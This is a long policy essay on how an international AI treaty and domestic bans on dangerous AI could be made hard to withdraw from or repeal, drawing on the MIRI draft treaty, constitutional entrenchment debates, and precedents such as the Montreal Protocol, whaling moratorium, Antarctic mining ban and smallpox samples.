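American law requires most nuclear cooperation agreements to let the United States demand the return of materials and equipment it supplied if the partner tests a bomb or ends international inspections. In 2009 the Security Council encouraged other suppliers to adopt similar terms and to require continued inspection of what they had supplied after a withdrawal. Article 70 of the Vienna Convention allows such terms. But a state that has decided to break out has little reason to return equipment it needs or to let inspectors stay.

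Scher and colleagues describe three stronger remedies that they left out of the draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each country permanently disable the other's clusters. Chips could carry locks that need regular approval from several governments, so that a withdrawing country's chips would stop working if the others withheld approval. Members could keep important equipment in third countries, which could seize it.

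The chip locks have the safer default, like the English Mutiny Acts, because the permission ends if nobody renews it. But they would also let a rival switch off computers that hospitals and banks depend on, and a flaw in the lock could defeat the whole scheme. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip controls able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop. None of these remedies can take back what a withdrawing state's engineers learned while it was in the treaty.

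### The MIRI draft agreement

MIRI's technical governance team published its fifteen-article draft in November 2025. The draft aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until people can do so safely, which the team thinks could take decades. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. The second ban is included because between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and many are freely available. For new runs above 10²² FLOP, on-site American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the training code before work began.

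Members would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares the limit to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. By the formula above, with the same assumptions, a single cluster at this limit would become fast enough for a breakout only after seven to eight years, even if the draft's limits on research did not slow efficiency gains.

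Scher and colleagues considered a stricter version that would dismantle existing chips and the factories that make them, so a state that withdrew might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose instead to keep the chips running for permitted uses and rely on inspection. This choice preserves much of AI's present value but shortens breakout time from years to months for a state with enough chips.

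An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body under it would monitor chips and could change training limits, with a thirty-day procedure for emergencies. The Council would hold a review conference every three years. It could amend the agreement for every member, so two governments could impose new duties on all the others. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, an amendment does not bind a member that rejects it. A smaller state that gave up this protection would want a real right to withdraw.

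Under the draft, a member accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, and would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours once the Council ordered a challenge inspection. If trade sanctions and other pressure failed, or in an emergency, members could sabotage or bomb the facilities involved. These measures could shorten D + A to weeks for most countries. They are much less credible against the United States or China, which have nuclear weapons and can veto challenge inspections of their own sites. The draft partly makes up for the veto by having each of the two run its own intelligence effort.

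Article XV makes the agreement unlimited in duration. A member may leave on twelve months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During that year it must help the other members ensure it cannot build dangerous AI after leaving, by handing over its large clusters and advanced chip-making equipment or making them permanently unusable. After leaving, it would still face sabotage or attack if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties.

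If the leaver complied, B would lengthen from months to the years needed to rebuild an industry. But the procedure is weakest for the United States and China, the two members whose exit would matter most. Equipment that the leaver does not destroy must go to "Executive Council-approved control", and the Council acts by consensus. Unless the drafters suspended a departing member's vote, either country could veto every proposed destination for its own chips throughout its notice year.

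### Other AI texts

This problem is smaller in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version that If Anyone Builds It published online with a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its council has 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and makes most decisions by majority vote, including orders for challenge inspections. A withdrawing country could not block the disposal of its own chips. However, any single member could block an amendment to the main text. The United States and China would also have to accept being outvoted, so they would probably find the two-seat council easier to join.

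*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an earlier draft written while Miotti was at the AI company Conjecture, had a six-month notice period for withdrawal and let a departing member keep its chips. It set its ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, the same figure MIRI's team chose two years later, and required members to review that figure every year. At the eight-month halving rate, 10²⁴ FLOP could by the time of MIRI's draft train a model that would have needed about eight times as much computation in 2023.

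The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024, has the easiest exit. Under Article 35, a party may leave at any time without giving a reason, and the exit takes effect a little over three months later. This is reasonable because the convention commits governments to protect people's rights when they use AI and sets no limit on how capable a model may be. If a government left and later rejoined, people might suffer serious injustice in the meantime, but the exit would not by itself allow anyone to train a forbidden model.

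| Text | Notice | Reason for leaving | The leaver's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | A little over 3 months | None needed | No rule |
| Miotti's draft, 2023 | 6 months | Extraordinary events, which the leaver must describe | The leaver keeps them |
| MIRI draft, 2025 | 12 months | Extraordinary events, with no duty to describe them | Surrendered or disabled, overseen by the Executive Council |
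| Annotated book version, 2025 | 12 months | Extraordinary events, with no duty to describe them | Surrendered or disabled, overseen by an international agency |

### Would a treaty without an exit hold?

Drafters could forbid withdrawal outright, since a single breakout could be irreversible. States have occasionally accepted treaties that don't mention withdrawal, such as the UN Charter. Indonesia still left the UN in January 1965 and returned in September 1966, and the organisation treated its absence as a pause in cooperation. The lack of a withdrawal clause may have helped to bring Indonesia back. But 20 months away from an AI treaty would be long enough for a state with 100,000 chips to complete five of the runs in the table above.

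Removing the right to withdraw could also make secret breaches more likely. A government that can leave lawfully has some reason to give notice, because it avoids the penalties for cheating and keeps more of its reputation. Without a lawful way out, a government determined to leave can only cheat or leave without warning. The MIRI draft comes close to removing that option. A state that withdrew under Article XV would lose its large clusters and remain a possible target, so one that wanted to race would gain almost nothing by giving notice. The clause would mostly serve governments leaving for other reasons.

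Fewer states would join a closed treaty, too. Arms treaties almost always include an exit, and the US Senate, which must approve treaties by a two-thirds vote, would be unlikely to accept a permanent limit on the country's most important industry without one. The parties could still end a closed treaty under Article 54, for example if research showed the danger to be exaggerated, but only if they all agreed. A country that was behind in AI might prefer to keep the ban after its purpose had gone, and its veto could make the pause permanent, as Bostrom fears.

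The Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect wounded soldiers, prisoners and civilians in war, suggest a compromise. A state may normally leave them on a year's notice, but if it is at war when it gives notice, it stays bound until there is peace and the people the conventions protect have been released. An AI treaty could delay a state's exit until inspectors certified that the state's breakout time was longer than the other members needed to respond. On the assumptions above, a state with a million chips would first have to give up about 950,000 of them. A government that wanted to leave only because it disliked the treaty's budget or politics could meet that condition.

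A government that expelled the inspectors, as North Korea did, would ignore the condition. Other states' safety would then depend on how many chips it held at the time. The limit on chips outside their control therefore has to apply throughout a state's membership.

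## Constitutional entrenchment and its limits

An AI treaty works only while its members keep the domestic laws that implement it, and a simple majority can repeal an ordinary law. If a law forbids something that nobody could reverse, its supporters will want to make it harder to repeal. Constitutions have long protected some rules in this way, though lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether they should.

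### Degrees of entrenchment

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, entrenches its rules at two levels. Parliament can change most articles with two-thirds of the votes in both chambers. But Article 79(3) forbids any amendment that affects the division of the country into states, the states' part in making federal law, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. The drafters remembered March 1933, when the Reichstag gave Hitler's government the power to legislate alone. That law also needed two-thirds of the votes, and it passed by 444 to 94 with many opposition deputies under arrest or in hiding.

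| Device | Example | What people who want a change must do |
|---|---|---|
| None | The Sanders–Casar superintelligence ban | Pass an ordinary law |
| Supermajority | Most of the German Basic Law | Win two-thirds of both chambers |
| Double vote | Brazil's 1988 constitution | Win three-fifths of each chamber twice |
| Election in between | Norway's constitution | Propose the change before an election and win two-thirds after it |
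| Consent of other bodies | The US Constitution | Win two-thirds of both chambers and three-quarters of the states |
| Time lock | Bolivia's 1828 constitution | Wait until 1838 |
| Unamendable clause | Article 79(3) of the Basic Law | Replace the constitution |

Norway requires an election between the proposal of a constitutional amendment and the vote on it, which stops a majority that exists only briefly. A two-thirds rule also stops a lasting majority of 60 per cent, and that is much harder to justify.

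### Binding the next legislature

An ordinary legislature usually can't entrench its own laws. If Congress banned an AI technology and required a two-thirds vote of both chambers to repeal the ban, a later Congress could repeal both the ban and the requirement by a simple majority. The usual reason is that every legislature has the same authority as the one before it. Ohio's legislature once "permanently established" Canfield as a county seat, and when a later legislature moved the seat, the US Supreme Court upheld the move in 1879.

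Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, argue that courts and legislatures should discard the rule against legislative entrenchment. In their example, a law forbids bicycles in the park and requires a two-thirds majority to repeal the ban. A simple majority could first repeal that requirement and then the ban, so the two-thirds requirement must also cover its own repeal. A majority could also get round the law without repealing it, by fining police officers who ticket cyclists, or by closing the park and reopening it as a "recreational area". Posner and Vermeule reply that courts already have to recognise such tricks when people try to avoid a tax or a constitutional limit.

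They also point out that legislatures already control their successors through sunset clauses, which prevent a later legislature from keeping a law by doing nothing, much as entrenchment prevents it from repealing one. One answer is that a majority can re-enact an expired law the next day, whereas a 60 per cent majority cannot lawfully repeal a law protected by a two-thirds rule. This answer works for most laws but is weak for the five-year ban, because a single lapse could be enough for a developer to cross an irreversible threshold.

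If 51 per cent of a legislature could require 67 per cent for repeal, each party would entrench its programme whenever it held power. The legal scholars John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport, who defend the traditional rule, accept supermajority protection only for laws that a supermajority passed. Constitutional amendments usually meet that condition, but the United States rarely adopts them and last completed one in 1992.

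### Jefferson, Madison and the 19-year rule

In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, wrote to James Madison that no generation has a right to bind the next. The letter, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, starts from the principle that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and enjoy its produce but not use it up. Jefferson calculated from a French mortality table that half the people aged 21 or over at any time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He concluded that every public debt, law and constitution should expire after 19 years. At today's death rates in rich countries, the same calculation would give more than 30 years.

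Jefferson argued that the power to repeal laws was not enough for later generations, because factions, bribery and unequal representation can obstruct repeal. He considered a law that expires "much more manageable than one which needs a repeal".

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison replied the following February that the same obstacles would block renewal. If all laws expired together, property rights would lapse with them, and people would fight over the terms for restoring those rights. A constitution with an end date might leave the country without a government for a time, and would never gain the respect that comes with age. Madison preferred to assume that people consent to a law if they leave it in place.

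Madison also disputed the principle. He argued that the dead leave improvements as well as burdens, and that when a generation borrows money to repel an invader, its descendants benefit and can fairly help repay the debt. He thought a generation could pass on debts as long as they did not exceed the benefits. But he liked Jefferson's idea as a warning against "imposing unjust or unnecessary burdens" on later generations.

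### Ulysses and his crew

Modern defenders of entrenchment often compare a constitution to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without swimming to his death. The philosopher Jon Elster popularised the comparison in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) but later doubted that it fits constitutions. Elster (2000), in *Preface and Acknowledgments*, traces this change to the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that politicians want to tie other people's hands and never their own. Elster found this too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view. The same suspicion applies to AI rules, since a company with the strongest model might support an entrenched limit just above that model's capability.

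Holmes (1988) offered another defence of entrenchment in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*. According to Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, Holmes's argument is that people must settle how to decide before they can decide anything together, so a procedure that is hard to change makes later self-government possible.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected that the Ulysses story is a misleading analogy for constitutions. Ulysses was sane when he gave the order and enchanted when he wanted to break it, whereas the makers of a constitution and a later majority may both be sane and disagree. Pelc (2026) raises a similar difficulty in *Ulysses Unbound*, asking students how the crew know which Ulysses to trust. Waldron added that the crew had exact instructions, while judges must interpret a constitution. He also argued that a compulsory delay would be enough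 to deal with a passing panic.

Kis accepts these differences but thinks that people can have good reason to bind themselves even if they expect to stay calm and public-spirited. They need only believe that one procedure is more likely than another to reach the right decision. This argument suits a ban on an irreversible act, because its supporters don't have to claim that the legislators of 2040 will be worse than those of 2027. They can argue that a procedure is better if it takes two mistaken votes to cause disaster rather than one. Rothwell (2025) goes further in a doctoral dissertation, arguing that both sides wrongly assume that a commitment is real only if people impose it on themselves.

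### Entrenched mistakes

In the chapter *Ulysses Unbound* (2009), Elster quotes Spinoza, who approved of laws so firm that even a king could not repeal them. Spinoza's example, the Persian law in the Book of Daniel, is an odd choice because in that story courtiers trick King Darius into signing a decree that condemns Daniel, his best official. Darius regrets it the same day but still has to throw Daniel to the lions.

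The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg argues against entrenchment in general. *Explaining Legal Change and Entrenchment* (Schwartzberg, 2009) describes the readiness to change laws as a source of democratic pride since ancient Athens, and irrevocable laws as a way for democrats to restrain themselves. *Democracy and Legal Change*, Brettschneider's (2008) review of the book that the essay introduces, reports the book's conclusion that entrenchment damages democracy. Lawmakers are fallible, and entrenchment protects their errors from correction. It also shifts change to judges, who reinterpret the words that legislators may not amend.

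In March 1861 the United States Congress approved the Corwin Amendment, which would have entrenched one of the country's worst errors by forbidding any later amendment that gave Congress power to abolish slavery in the states. A few states ratified it before the Civil War made it moot.

In *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017), the constitutional scholar Yaniv Roznai defends unamendable clauses by distinguishing the people's original power to make a constitution from legislators' delegated power to amend it. On this account, an unamendable clause limits legislators but not the people, who can always adopt a new constitution. This defence answers part of Schwartzberg's complaint, but it also means that unamendable clauses are not necessarily permanent. By Roznai's count, about a sixth of the constitutions adopted before 1945 had such a clause, compared with more than half of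 those adopted from 1989 onwards.

### How long constitutions last

*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) identified 792 constitutions that independent states had adopted since 1789. By 2006, countries had replaced 518 of them and suspended another 82. The average constitution lasted 17 years, half had ended by age 18, and only 19 per cent reached 50. Their later work, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, puts the median lifespan at 19 years, the same figure Jefferson proposed. Constitutions in democracies last 43 years on average, according to the legal scholar Richard Albert, whom Leviton interviewed in *Made to Be Broken*.

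The 2007 study also estimated how easy each constitution was to amend, judging by its formal procedures. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13 per cent for one that was one standard deviation harder. Public ratification also helped constitutions last, but only in democracies.

Elkins and colleagues attribute the result to the behaviour of ambitious leaders. Brazil's 1934 constitution would have stopped President Getúlio Vargas from running again in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela, whose opponents could block amendments, oversaw new constitutions that lengthened presidential terms. In the 1990s and 2000s, presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia got amendments that let them run again, and the constitutions survived.

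This evidence offers little reassurance to anyone who wants to protect an AI ban, because the study measures how long a constitution lasts, not how long any rule in it lasts. Presidents overcame the term limits both by amending constitutions and by replacing them. Mexico is a better model. Its rule against re-electing presidents has held since 1917, apart from a brief relaxation in the 1920s, and Elkins and colleagues attribute this to the constitution's legitimacy.

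The formal amendment procedure may also matter less than it seems. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports that Ginsburg and Melton attribute the 200-year life of Norway's constitution to how easily it can change, although its rules look demanding on paper. Their paper *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014) found that a country's amendment culture, measured by its past rate of amendment, predicts change better than its amendment rule does. Drafters who choose an amendment rule have little influence over that culture.

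Entrenchment may therefore mainly delay change. *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, argues that if voters' views keep moving in one direction, entrenched law eventually becomes as unstable as ordinary law, and less popular. For example, if support for lifting an AI ban began at 40 per cent and rose by three points a year, it would pass one half after about 3.3 years and two-thirds after 8.9, so a two-thirds rule would delay repeal by about five and a half years compared with a simple majority.

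### Unamendable clauses that gave way

One way people have defeated supposedly unchangeable rules is the two-step repeal that Posner and Vermeule describe, which removes a rule's protection first and then the rule itself. In 431 BC Athens set aside 1,000 talents of silver in case an enemy fleet attacked the city, and made it a capital offence to propose spending the money on anything else. Thucydides records that when the island of Chios revolted in 412, the Athenians cancelled the penalty and then spent the money.

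Portugal's 1976 constitution, written after a left-wing revolution, banned amendments that would end collective ownership of the main means of production. In 1989 parliament amended the clause containing this ban, and the government then privatised state companies. Honduras's 1982 constitution limited presidents to one term, forbade amending that limit, and removed from office anyone who proposed doing so. The Supreme Court set the limit aside in 2015, and President Juan Orlando Hernández won re-election in 2017.

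Courts sometimes enforce these clauses. In 2008 Turkey's Constitutional Court annulled amendments meant to let women wear headscarves at universities, because it found they violated the unamendable principle of secularism. But in 2010 the higher education authority told a university not to remove students from class for wearing them, and the ban soon fell out of use. In its first 70 years, Germany's Constitutional Court never struck down an amendment under Article 79(3). In 1970 it upheld one that let the state tap telephones without judicial review, although three judges thought it violated the clause.

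The Portuguese clause lasted 13 years and the Honduran one 33. The Honduran term limit was still useful, because it applied at every election in those years. One ruling could also end a ban on an irreversible act after 33 years, but once the act was carried out, restoring the ban would not undo it.

### The case for entrenching a ban

A ban on an irreversible AI act mostly preserves the choices of later generations, so it largely avoids Jefferson's complaint that the dead take choices away from the living. If legislators entrench a ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models in 2027, their successors in 2050 can still lift it if they have enough votes, but no vote could reverse a publication that the 2027 legislators had allowed. Jefferson thought a generation could refuse to pay its predecessors' debts, but it could not withdraw a model that its predecessors let be published. Monticello's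 *Generational Debt* explains his principle that the living have a right only to what they can fairly use in their own lifetimes. A decision that settles who or what controls the world afterwards goes well beyond that right.

Simple majority rule also lets the most permissive legislature decide for all the others. If each of ten successive legislatures has a 20 per cent chance of having a majority that wants to allow the act, on average eight would refuse, but the chance that at least one allows it is 89 per cent. If the constitution required majorities in two consecutive legislatures, the chance would fall to 27 per cent. The real improvement would be smaller, because neighbouring legislatures tend to resemble each other. Requiring an intervening election still provides much of the protection of a two-thirds rule, without letting a third of the members block everyone else indefinitely.

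A ban on systems that could escape human control has a further justification. Waldron accepted rules about how to decide more readily than rules that exclude particular decisions. This ban excludes a decision, but it does so to ensure that people can still make decisions together, which was also Holmes's concern.

Philosophers concerned with the long-term future call permanent rule by the dead *lock-in*. William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) warns that advanced AI could let one group fix its values for a very long time. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-in* (2022) that AI systems could preserve an exact statement of a set of values and run institutions that pursue those values for millions of years or more. Events that usually end constitutions, such as coups or generational change, might no longer do so. MacAskill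 admits the paradox that preventing a more complete lock-in of values may require locking in some institutions.

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that delay can close off options because some good agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. In its example, the United States and China each have an even chance of controlling 10,000 units of future resources or being left with one. If each cares about the order of magnitude of its share, the gamble is worth the same as a certain 100 units, so both should prefer a guaranteed 5,000. Once one side is clearly ahead, it has much less reason to share. The same reasoning supports an early mutual ban. The essay's main reason for caution is that people would be making very consequential commitments before they were wise enough to judge them. It suggests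 that expiry dates could limit the damage, but notes that both sides might race for a strong bargaining position as the date approached.

### Definitions that go out of date

The argument for keeping options open assumes that the ban will continue to forbid the dangerous act. Germany's 1871 constitution devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and telegraphs, as Elkins and colleagues note, and an entrenched AI rule could become outdated much faster. Suppose a constitution forbade training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. If training efficiency kept doubling every eight months, then after ten years a developer could stay within the limit and train a model that would have needed about 33,000 times as much computation when the ban was adopted. The ban would be just as hard to repeal, but it would no longer prevent what its drafters feared.

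Entrenching a number is therefore a mistake. A constitution could instead define the forbidden act by its effect, such as releasing a model that gives anyone who downloads it the means to kill large numbers of people, and require the legislature to set measurable limits that serve this purpose. A majority that wanted to permit the act could then raise the limit to 10³⁰ without amending the constitution, much as Posner and Vermeule's majority renames the park. A court would have to decide whether the new limit still served the purpose, which brings back Waldron's worry about judges. *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment* (Gilbert, 2019) gives some support for accepting that risk. Outdated laws need major change, but entrenchment encourages only minor change, and judges can sometimes update such laws in a way that voters cannot.

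Judges are slow, and few know much about AI training, so the court would at least need the power to suspend a new limit while it heard the case.

### Inspectors who outlast the danger

A constitutional clause does not enforce itself. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, asks how political arrangements become entrenched against opposition, and Levinson and Sachs (2015) distinguish formal from functional entrenchment, in which a law survives because of its political effects. An AI ban would start with little functional protection because its benefits would be spread across everyone, including people not yet born, while its costs would fall on a few rich companies. An inspection agency would give the ban an organised defender with staff, a budget and expertise.

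The same agency would then have an interest in finding that the danger had not passed. To enforce the ban, it would need to know where the world's advanced chips were and how people were using them. That information would be valuable to any government that wanted to watch its critics or favour certain companies. Forethought observes that once an international enforcer is strong enough to be credible, "capturing or influencing it becomes the highest-stakes game in town". The essay suggests that AI systems with verifiable, tamper-proof motives might run such a body. But anybody who could build and verify such systems would have solved much of the problem that justified the ban.

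This objection is serious because the capture of an enforcement agency might itself be irreversible. It is an argument against entrenching the agency, but not against the ban. A constitution could protect the ban and leave the agency to ordinary law, so that a majority could divide it, replace its head or narrow its powers. If the agency's authority also had to be renewed regularly, as the English Mutiny Acts were, the legislature could control it more tightly, but a missed renewal would leave the ban without inspectors. To prevent this, the law could pass the basic task of counting chips to an existing body, such as the nuclear regulator, until the legislature voted. A global agency would be harder to control this way because no single electorate could replace its leaders.

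### What later people would lose

A ban keeps a choice open only for people who live long enough to make it. Under Madison's test, the burdens passed on should not exceed the benefits. Whether a ban passes depends on the danger and on how long the ban lasts, as the economics of waiting showed. Entrenchment adds a separate burden because it keeps the ban in place after a majority wants to lift it, until support reaches the required supermajority.

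In the earlier example, a two-thirds rule added about five and a half years. If the forbidden AI would have saved one in ten of the roughly 170,000 people who die each day, the delay would lead to about 35 million deaths, or 0.4 per cent of the people now alive. Counting only people now alive, the two-thirds rule would be worth having if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. If the AI could prevent nine deaths in ten, the required reduction would be nearly 4 points. People who also count future generations would accept the delay for a much smaller reduction in risk.

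Such a calculation can justify an unamendable clause only if the banned act will always be too dangerous, because the delay has no end. People who became convinced the danger had passed would have to replace the whole constitution to lift one ban, and leaders like Vargas and Chávez have used new constitutions to give themselves more power.

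## Rules that are easier to tighten than to loosen

A two-thirds rule usually makes a ban as hard to strengthen as to lift, even though wrongly loosening a ban on an irreversible act is much worse than wrongly tightening it. A developer who stops work because of a mistaken tightening can start again once legislators correct it, but after a mistaken loosening, somebody may do the banned act before legislators can reverse the change. An *asymmetric amendment rule* sets a low bar for tightening and a high bar for loosening, and leaves the restriction in force if nobody acts.

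More precisely, the change that people could still reverse should be the easier one to make. That is normally the stricter change, but not always, since destroying the last samples of a deadly virus would be both strict and irreversible.

### How much higher the bar should be

Suppose a legislature voting on whether to lift a ban gets it wrong one time in five, whether the banned act is dangerous or safe. With a single vote, it has a 20 per cent chance of allowing a dangerous act and the same chance of keeping a needless ban. If lifting the ban takes two votes in favour, and the errors are independent, the chance of allowing a dangerous act falls to 4 per cent, but the chance of keeping a needless ban rises to 36 per cent.

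As with sunset clauses, let θ be the chance of danger, L the harm and D the cost of keeping a needless ban until the next review. The extra vote saves 0.16 × θL on average and costs 0.16 × (1 − θ)D, so it is worth having when

L / D > (1 − θ) / θ

With θ at 0.1, the harm has to be more than nine times the loss from delay. Legislators who were wrong last year will often be wrong again this year, so in practice the extra vote does less good and less damage. If errors repeat equally often in both directions, the condition stays the same.

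The same arithmetic supports making the rule easy to tighten. If either of two bodies can tighten it alone, the chance that both miss a real danger is 4 per cent, and the chance that at least one raises a false alarm is 36 per cent. For an ordinary rule, where L and D are of similar size, neither refinement is worthwhile.

### Quick adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Members can change the timetable for a chemical already on its lists through an *adjustment*. They must receive the proposal six months before the meeting and try to reach consensus. As a last resort, they can adopt it by a two-thirds majority, according to the treaty text published by METI, Japan's economy ministry. An adjustment binds every member, including those that opposed it, and normally takes effect six months after members receive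 notice, according to the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

The two-thirds majority originally had to represent at least half of the members' consumption of the chemicals, which gave the largest users a veto. An amendment agreed in London in 1990, published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, replaced that consumption requirement with separate majorities among developing countries and among the other members.

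The 1987 Montreal Protocol told industrial countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons, the main group of chemicals it controlled, by the end of the century. In 1990 members agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. They must assess the controls at least every four years, and the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists four rounds of changes by 1997. Members have never needed the two-thirds vote, though the possibility of one probably discouraged holding out.

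Adding a new chemical is slower because it takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Members agreed in 2016 to cut hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced the older chemicals but warm the climate, and the United States ratified that amendment in 2022. An AI treaty built this way could lower a compute limit within a year but might need many years to cover a training method that its drafters did not foresee.

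The text does not make loosening harder than tightening. In 2018 members used an adjustment to permit small quantities of chemicals due for phase-out, partly for servicing old fire-protection equipment. Members have mostly tightened the rules because manufacturers found affordable substitutes and the scientific findings grew more worrying. Neither reason would necessarily hold for AI, where the forbidden product might be far more valuable than any substitute.

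### The whaling moratorium

The International Whaling Commission sets catch limits in a binding schedule, which members can change only with three-quarters of the votes cast. In 1982 they voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set every commercial limit at zero from the 1985/86 season. If two supporters had voted against, the moratorium would have failed.

The text of the whaling moratorium, in the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, provided for a "comprehensive assessment" of its effects by 1990 at the latest, but did not require members to approve the moratorium again. Caron (1995) points out in *The International Whaling Commission and the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission* that lifting the ban took the same three-quarters majority as adopting it, so just over a quarter of the votes would be enough to keep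 it.

The Commission's scientists developed a method for setting safe catch limits, which the Commission accepted in 1994. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *69th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission (IWC69)* (2024) recounts that members never applied it because they could not agree on the inspections to go with it, and that they acknowledged the impasse in 2007. The chair of the scientific committee had resigned in 1993 over the Commission's refusal to act on the committee's advice.

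In 2006 members voted 33 to 32 for a statement that the moratorium was no longer necessary, as the Taipei Times (2006) reported, but a simple majority cannot change the schedule. In 2018 Japan proposed to allow hunting of stocks that the scientists judged healthy. The proposal needed 51 of the 68 votes cast and lost by 41 to 27, according to Scroll.in's *Japan to quit International Whaling Commission, resume commercial hunts from July 2019*. Japan left the Commission on 1 July 2019. The moratorium was still in force in October 2026, when *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026) reported that a resolution to open a path back to commercial whaling had failed to reach a vote at a meeting in Hobart.

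The three-quarters rule has also obstructed conservation. At the same meeting, a proposal for a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic failed, as it had at several earlier ones. Members need the same majority to add protection as to remove it, so the rule mostly preserves what they decided in the 1980s and 1990s.

The moratorium also never bound the countries that most wanted to hunt. The treaty lets a member exempt itself from a change by objecting to it, and Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union did so. Japan withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its fishing rights in American waters. Norway kept its objection and still hunts. Iceland left in 1992, rejoined in 2002 with an objection and resumed commercial whaling in 2006. Even so, commercial hunts have recently killed about a thousand whales a year or fewer, down from nearly 70,000 a year in the 1960s. The rule worked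 well despite these exceptions because taking a few hundred whales from healthy stocks does little lasting harm, whereas a ban on training a dangerous model would fail if three countries were exempt.

### The Antarctic reviews

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and sets aside territorial claims. The countries that do substantial research there, known as consultative parties, can amend it at any time if they all agree. Since June 1991, thirty years after the treaty took effect, any of them has also been able to call a review conference, which can approve changes by majority. All the consultative parties must still ratify a change, and if they have not done so within two years, any member can give notice to leave. Nobody has called the conference, and the treaty has stayed in force because it allowed a review after thirty years but did not expire then.

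In 1988 governments finished an agreement that would have allowed regulated mining in Antarctica. Tracey, in *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection*, credits Australia, joined by France, with a pivotal role in the decision not to bring that agreement into force. The protocol that Antarctic Treaty members signed in Madrid in 1991 instead prohibits all mineral activity except scientific research.

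The Antarctic mining ban has no end date, though people often believe it expires in 2048. Until then, members can change the protocol only by unanimous agreement of the consultative parties, according to the explanatory notes to the United Kingdom's *Antarctic Act 2013* (2013). After that, any consultative party can call a review conference under Article 25. According to *Introducing the Protocol*, by ASOC, a coalition of environmental groups, lifting the ban there would take a majority of members, including three-quarters of the countries that were consultative parties in 1991. Three-quarters of the current consultative parties would then have to ratify the change, including every one from 1991. There were 26 that year, so 20 of them would have to vote to lift the ban, and any of the 26 could block it by not ratifying.

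Even then, the ban would continue unless a binding set of rules for mining was in force. This condition applies only to lifting the ban, so the protocol makes loosening harder than tightening. At the request of the United States, the protocol also lets any member leave on two years' notice if a change adopted at the conference has not taken effect within three years.

The Antarctic mining ban's good record is weak evidence that it would hold under pressure, because no company has had a serious commercial reason to mine there. The Australian Antarctic Division's *The Madrid Protocol* notes that members regularly reaffirm the ban, but this is easy to do when they give up little by keeping it.

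### The last smallpox samples

The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the World Health Organization's member states, declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Within a few years only two centres, one American and one Soviet, held known samples of the virus. The Assembly can recommend destroying them, and in practice decides by consensus, but the two governments that hold the samples do not have to comply.

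Destroying the virus samples sounded safer, but it would permanently end any research that needed the live virus. Keeping them carried a real risk, since a laboratory escape in Birmingham, England, had killed a medical photographer, Janet Parker, in 1978. But governments that kept the samples could still destroy them later.

Expert advisers proposed destroying the smallpox virus samples by the end of 1993, and later by mid-1995. In 1996 the World Health Assembly recommended destroying them on 30 June 1999, but required a further decision first, so the samples would survive if members did nothing. In 1999 it postponed destruction until 2002 at the latest, and in 2002 it extended the delay without setting a new date. It returned to the question in 2011, 2014 and 2019 and still set no date. Each postponement was defensible, since researchers were using the virus to test drugs and vaccines. Together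 the postponements resemble a pause that never ends, except that they delayed the destruction of something dangerous.

Meanwhile, destroying the smallpox samples became a less permanent decision. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in the 1990s. In 2018 a Canadian team led by David Evans published its method for building horsepox, a close relative, from DNA fragments ordered from a commercial supplier, at a reported cost of about $100,000. Anyone who could do the same with smallpox could recreate it after both governments had destroyed their samples. Destroying the samples would therefore hinder research less than it once would have, but it would also protect the public less.

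An AI ban could go through the same change. If somebody publishes a model with a dangerous ability, a ban on publishing equally capable models protects people much less, even if the ban is still hard to lift. Reviewers should therefore check whether the forbidden act is still the irreversible step, as well as whether it is dangerous.

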